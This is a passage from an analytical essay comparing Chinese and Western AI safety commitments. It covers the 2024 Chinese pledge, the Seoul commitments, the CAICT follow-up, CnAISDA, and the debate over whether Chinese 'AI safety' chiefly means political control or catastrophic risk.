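The dispute became more specific over the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed on 24 December 2024. The industry alliance that had written the 2019 Joint Pledge organised the commitments with CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to set up dedicated safety teams, red-team their models (have testers try to make them misbehave), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and study the safety of advanced AI, especially agents and robots.

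Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the language in this text was identical to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | Chinese industry alliance, with CAICT |
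| First signatories | 16 companies, one of them Chinese (Zhipu) | 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu |
| Shared promises | Red teaming, transparency, internal safety structures | The same |
| Main difference | Companies set limits for severe risks and plan what to do if a model reaches them | More detail on data, infrastructure and open-source models; no comparable focus on limits |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

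Singer saw "a surprising consensus" in these similarities and thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. On this view, a separate Chinese document was a step towards agreement rather than a refusal to join. Chinese policymakers often launch a domestic version of an international idea in the Party's own language before they accept the idea, because a policy lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. For instance, the government announced the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

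Singer also expected the promises to matter because the industry ministry backed CAICT and the alliance. The alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including the Joint Pledge, had already formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

That precedent also supports Colville's reading, because although the rules turned voluntary promises into legal duties, one of their central aims was to control information. An alliance pledge may therefore be a good sign that regulation is coming but give little indication of which risks regulators will put first.

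Colville read the pledge differently. Most of its signatories had also helped with the standards that define unsafe chatbot answers, as had two scientists who co-wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville took this as a sign that the companies understood "AI safety and security", the phrase in the pledge's English version, as the regulator did, with political security first.

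The evidence may not support this. A company needs the regulator's approval to sell a chatbot, so its engineers have good reason to help write the standard even if they also worry about bioweapons. The promises that Concordia AI lists also don't mention socialist values or social stability. But Colville's reading could apply to the promise of red teaming, because a tester can search for dangerous chemistry or for banned political opinions. A company could run the political questions it already needs for its filing and reasonably claim to have done some red teaming.

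The lack of limits in the Chinese commitments matters more than the ambiguous word. At Seoul, companies agreed to decide in advance which dangers would be unacceptable, so an outsider could later ask whether a model posed them. A Chinese signatory could test a model, find a serious danger and release it anyway without clearly breaking its promise. Singer noticed this difference and suggested that the government did not want to appear to be overregulating AI while it needed the technology for economic growth. The "consensus" therefore covered the need for safeguards but not when a company should stop.

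### What the signatories did next

CAICT quickly followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they handle dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI saw this as a sign that CAICT seriously intended to carry out the commitments, although CAICT had no means of enforcing them.

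In July 2025, companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, whose earlier signature had attracted much of the foreign attention, did not sign again. AI Frontiers does not explain why. The company could have changed its mind, or it could simply avoid public events.

The record on the Seoul promises was worse. Two more Chinese companies had joined Zhipu in making them by early 2025, but AI Frontiers found after the Shanghai conference that none of the three had done what it promised. Compliance was also uneven outside China. Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments, and neither forbade the self-training model it later hoped to build, though the limits discussed at Seoul would be most useful for that kind of development.

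The July renewal took place under a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). A group of Chinese institutes had launched it in Paris that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In its founding document, the association called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This was closer to the Seoul approach than the companies' pledge was. But AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

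The association's Chinese name also differs from its English one. In Chinese it is a "research network" for AI fazhan yu anquan (发展与安全), "development and safety", while the English name puts safety first. Either order can be innocent, but foreign safety institutes see the English one. Singer, Elmgren and Guest interviewed dozens of people about the association for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They concluded that its leading experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports it mostly to take part in international discussions. The old suspicion of image-making therefore applies better to the government's motives than to the scientists'.

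### Do shared words predict shared practice?

The most systematic comparison of texts supports limited convergence. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors independently judged whether the two countries' understanding of each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

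| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

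The pattern fits several of the Western readings. Chinese and American authors overlap most on engineering terms such as reliability, which they define in similar ways, and least on privacy, the example Roberts and colleagues had used to argue that similar principles would produce different results. The two countries also agree more about the risks than about how to respond to them, so a shared list of risks may be a poor basis for predicting policy.

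The study's numbers need careful reading, partly because in places they compare Chinese firms with the US government. Companies wrote 48 percent of the Chinese passages but only 12 percent of the American ones, most of which came from federal agencies and the White House. A major American source was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump withdrew in January 2025, before the study appeared. The researchers also relied on discussion to code the passages and did not calculate how often independent readers would have agreed. A repeat of the study in late 2026 could give quite different results, partly because Chinese texts have since become much more explicit about loss of control.

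Even when China and the United States name the same danger, they may test for it differently. CAICT's safety benchmark first listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. A tester working from that list would check whether the model produces forbidden text. The test in Biden's order was whether AI makes a chemical weapon easier to build than it would be with an internet search. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one by helping a user solve a dozen harmless-looking laboratory problems. CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", though the new name does not by itself change the test.

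### Censorship and catastrophe

Optimists and sceptics also disagree about whether political control leaves room for work on catastrophic risks. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, the European specialists Arcesati and Creemers comment on translated Chinese texts. Creemers concludes that managing risk is a first priority, particularly where AI threatens "regime integrity". If this is right, a company with a small safety team will work first on how its product answers political questions, since a mistake there could keep the product off the market. Rules on loss of control carry less legal weight, so work on that risk is easier to postpone.

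But the same institutions can do both kinds of work. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have between them tested models for answers that might harm China's national image and for help with making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. In late 2024 an expert at a think tank close to the security services published an essay on AI and national security. As Concordia AI summarises it, the essay discusses biological and chemical weapons, social disruption and the danger that China might develop AI more slowly than other countries, all of which fit under anquan.

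The last of those dangers may be the government's main competing concern. Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese AI policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on how far ahead or behind leaders believe China is. When leaders think China is falling behind, they have a reason to loosen both censorship rules and safety requirements. The industry ministry's support for a voluntary pledge without firm limits fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a plan to put political security first.

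Two months after Colville's article appeared, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle. This weakens any claim that Chinese officials mean only political control when they write about AI safety, but it does not answer Colville's deeper objection. Colville cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. By that definition, China could keep AI under human control and still cause a catastrophe by using it this way. Sheehan and Singer mostly use "catastrophic" for harms such as AI-assisted weapons or a system that nobody can stop. Part of the dispute about convergence is therefore about what "catastrophic" means, which better evidence about China cannot settle.
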